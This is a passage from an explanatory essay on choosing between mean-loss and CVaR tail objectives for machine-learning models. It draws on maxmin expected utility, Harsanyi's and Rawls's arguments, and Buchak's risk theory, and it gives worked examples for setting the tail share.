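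The working-paper version of *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* includes a weaker form of independence among its axioms. Preferences between options must stay the same only when the options are mixed with a constant option, one that gives the same result in every state of the world. This mixing takes place within each state, as in the averaging example, so the CVaR satisfies the axiom. Minimising the CVaR is a special case of the paper's rule, in which the set of priors contains every task distribution that multiplies no task's probability by more than 1/s.

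This argument gives even someone who wants a low mean loss a reason to use a tail objective, if they do not know which task distribution to average over. When the distribution is known, the set of possible distributions contains only that one, and the rule reduces to minimising the mean loss.

Someone who can assign probabilities to the possible distributions may not need the rule either. Suppose the rare task in the two-task example will make up either 5% or 50% of deployment, and the two are equally likely. Its expected share is 27.5%, so minimising the mean gives θ = 0.275. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule guards against the 50% case and gives θ = 0.5. The choice between them depends on whether "equally likely" is based on evidence or on a lack of it. The encyclopedia also reports the view that ambiguity aversion has no good practical justification, and the worry that such rules lead to bad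 sequences of choices over time.

### When the tasks are different people

In all these arguments one person or organisation bears the losses, so a good result on one task can make up for a bad one on another. The long-run argument does not apply when each task serves a different person, because good results for one person do not compensate another for bad ones. A user with a rare accent, for example, suffers the speech model's errors every day, however well it works for other users.

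The economist John Harsanyi argued for the average. He imagined someone who must choose between social arrangements and has an equal chance of becoming any member of society. If that person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Harsanyi also proved that if each individual's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

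The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. His choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, and they are choosing for their whole lives. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms, this is the extreme case where the set contains every distribution. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single program is only an analogy.

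Buchak's theory allows a compromise between the average and the worst case. According to the encyclopedia, the risk function can be seen as dividing benefits fairly among one's possible future selves. A chooser who might turn out to be anyone, and who gives more weight to the worse positions without ignoring the others, would favour such a compromise.

A common objection to helping only the worst-off is that everyone else may become much worse off for a tiny improvement. Suppose 999 users have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.0. A change that lowers the one user's loss to 1.99 and raises everyone else's to 1.1 improves the worst case. But with s = 0.1, the tail contains 100 people and the change raises the CVaR from 0.119 to about 1.11, so minimising CVaR rules it out. With a tail of k people, minimising CVaR favours such a change only if the worst-off person's loss falls by more than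 the total rise in the other k − 1 losses. People outside the tail remain unprotected as long as their losses stay below those inside it.

The objective also needs losses that are comparable between people. If utility measures only a person's own preferences, there is no clear sense in which Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10, according to the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility. A squared error of 2 may be a nuisance to one user and dangerous to another. Harsanyi's average requires comparing how much people gain and lose, while Rawls's rule requires only knowing who is worst off. Excess loss does not solve this problem, because it measures how much a model could improve, not how much a person suffers.

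### Setting the tail share

If one organisation bears the total of many small, independent losses, s should be 1 and the losses should stay on their original scale. If the losses are few, large or linked, a developer who accepts the independence axiom should still use s = 1 but choose a scale for the losses. The developer can do this by asking what probability of a loss of 2, with no loss otherwise, is as bad as a certain loss of 1. If the answer is one half, the losses should stay as they are. An answer of one quarter is consistent with squaring them.

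A developer who rejects the axiom can choose s by asking a similar question. The CVaR of a loss of 1 that occurs with probability p is p/s, up to a maximum of 1. Someone who finds a 5% chance of that loss as bad as a certain loss of 0.25 should therefore use s = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. But with s = 0.2, a 20% chance of a loss of 1 has the same CVaR as a certain loss of 1. Anyone who considers the certain loss worse would do better with a blend of the mean and the CVaR, or with another risk function.

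When the task distribution is uncertain, attitudes to risk need not matter. The largest factor by which any task's probability could plausibly grow determines s, as in the rough roads example. If only one proportion is uncertain, minimising the highest mean over its plausible values is less conservative.

When the losses fall on different people, it makes sense to average each person's losses over their own tasks first, because good and bad results for the same person can offset each other, and then take the tail over people. The smallest group the developer wants to protect again sets the upper limit on s. If that group is 2% of users, the tail of a batch of 50 people contains only one person, so a list of known groups may be more practical if the developer can identify them.
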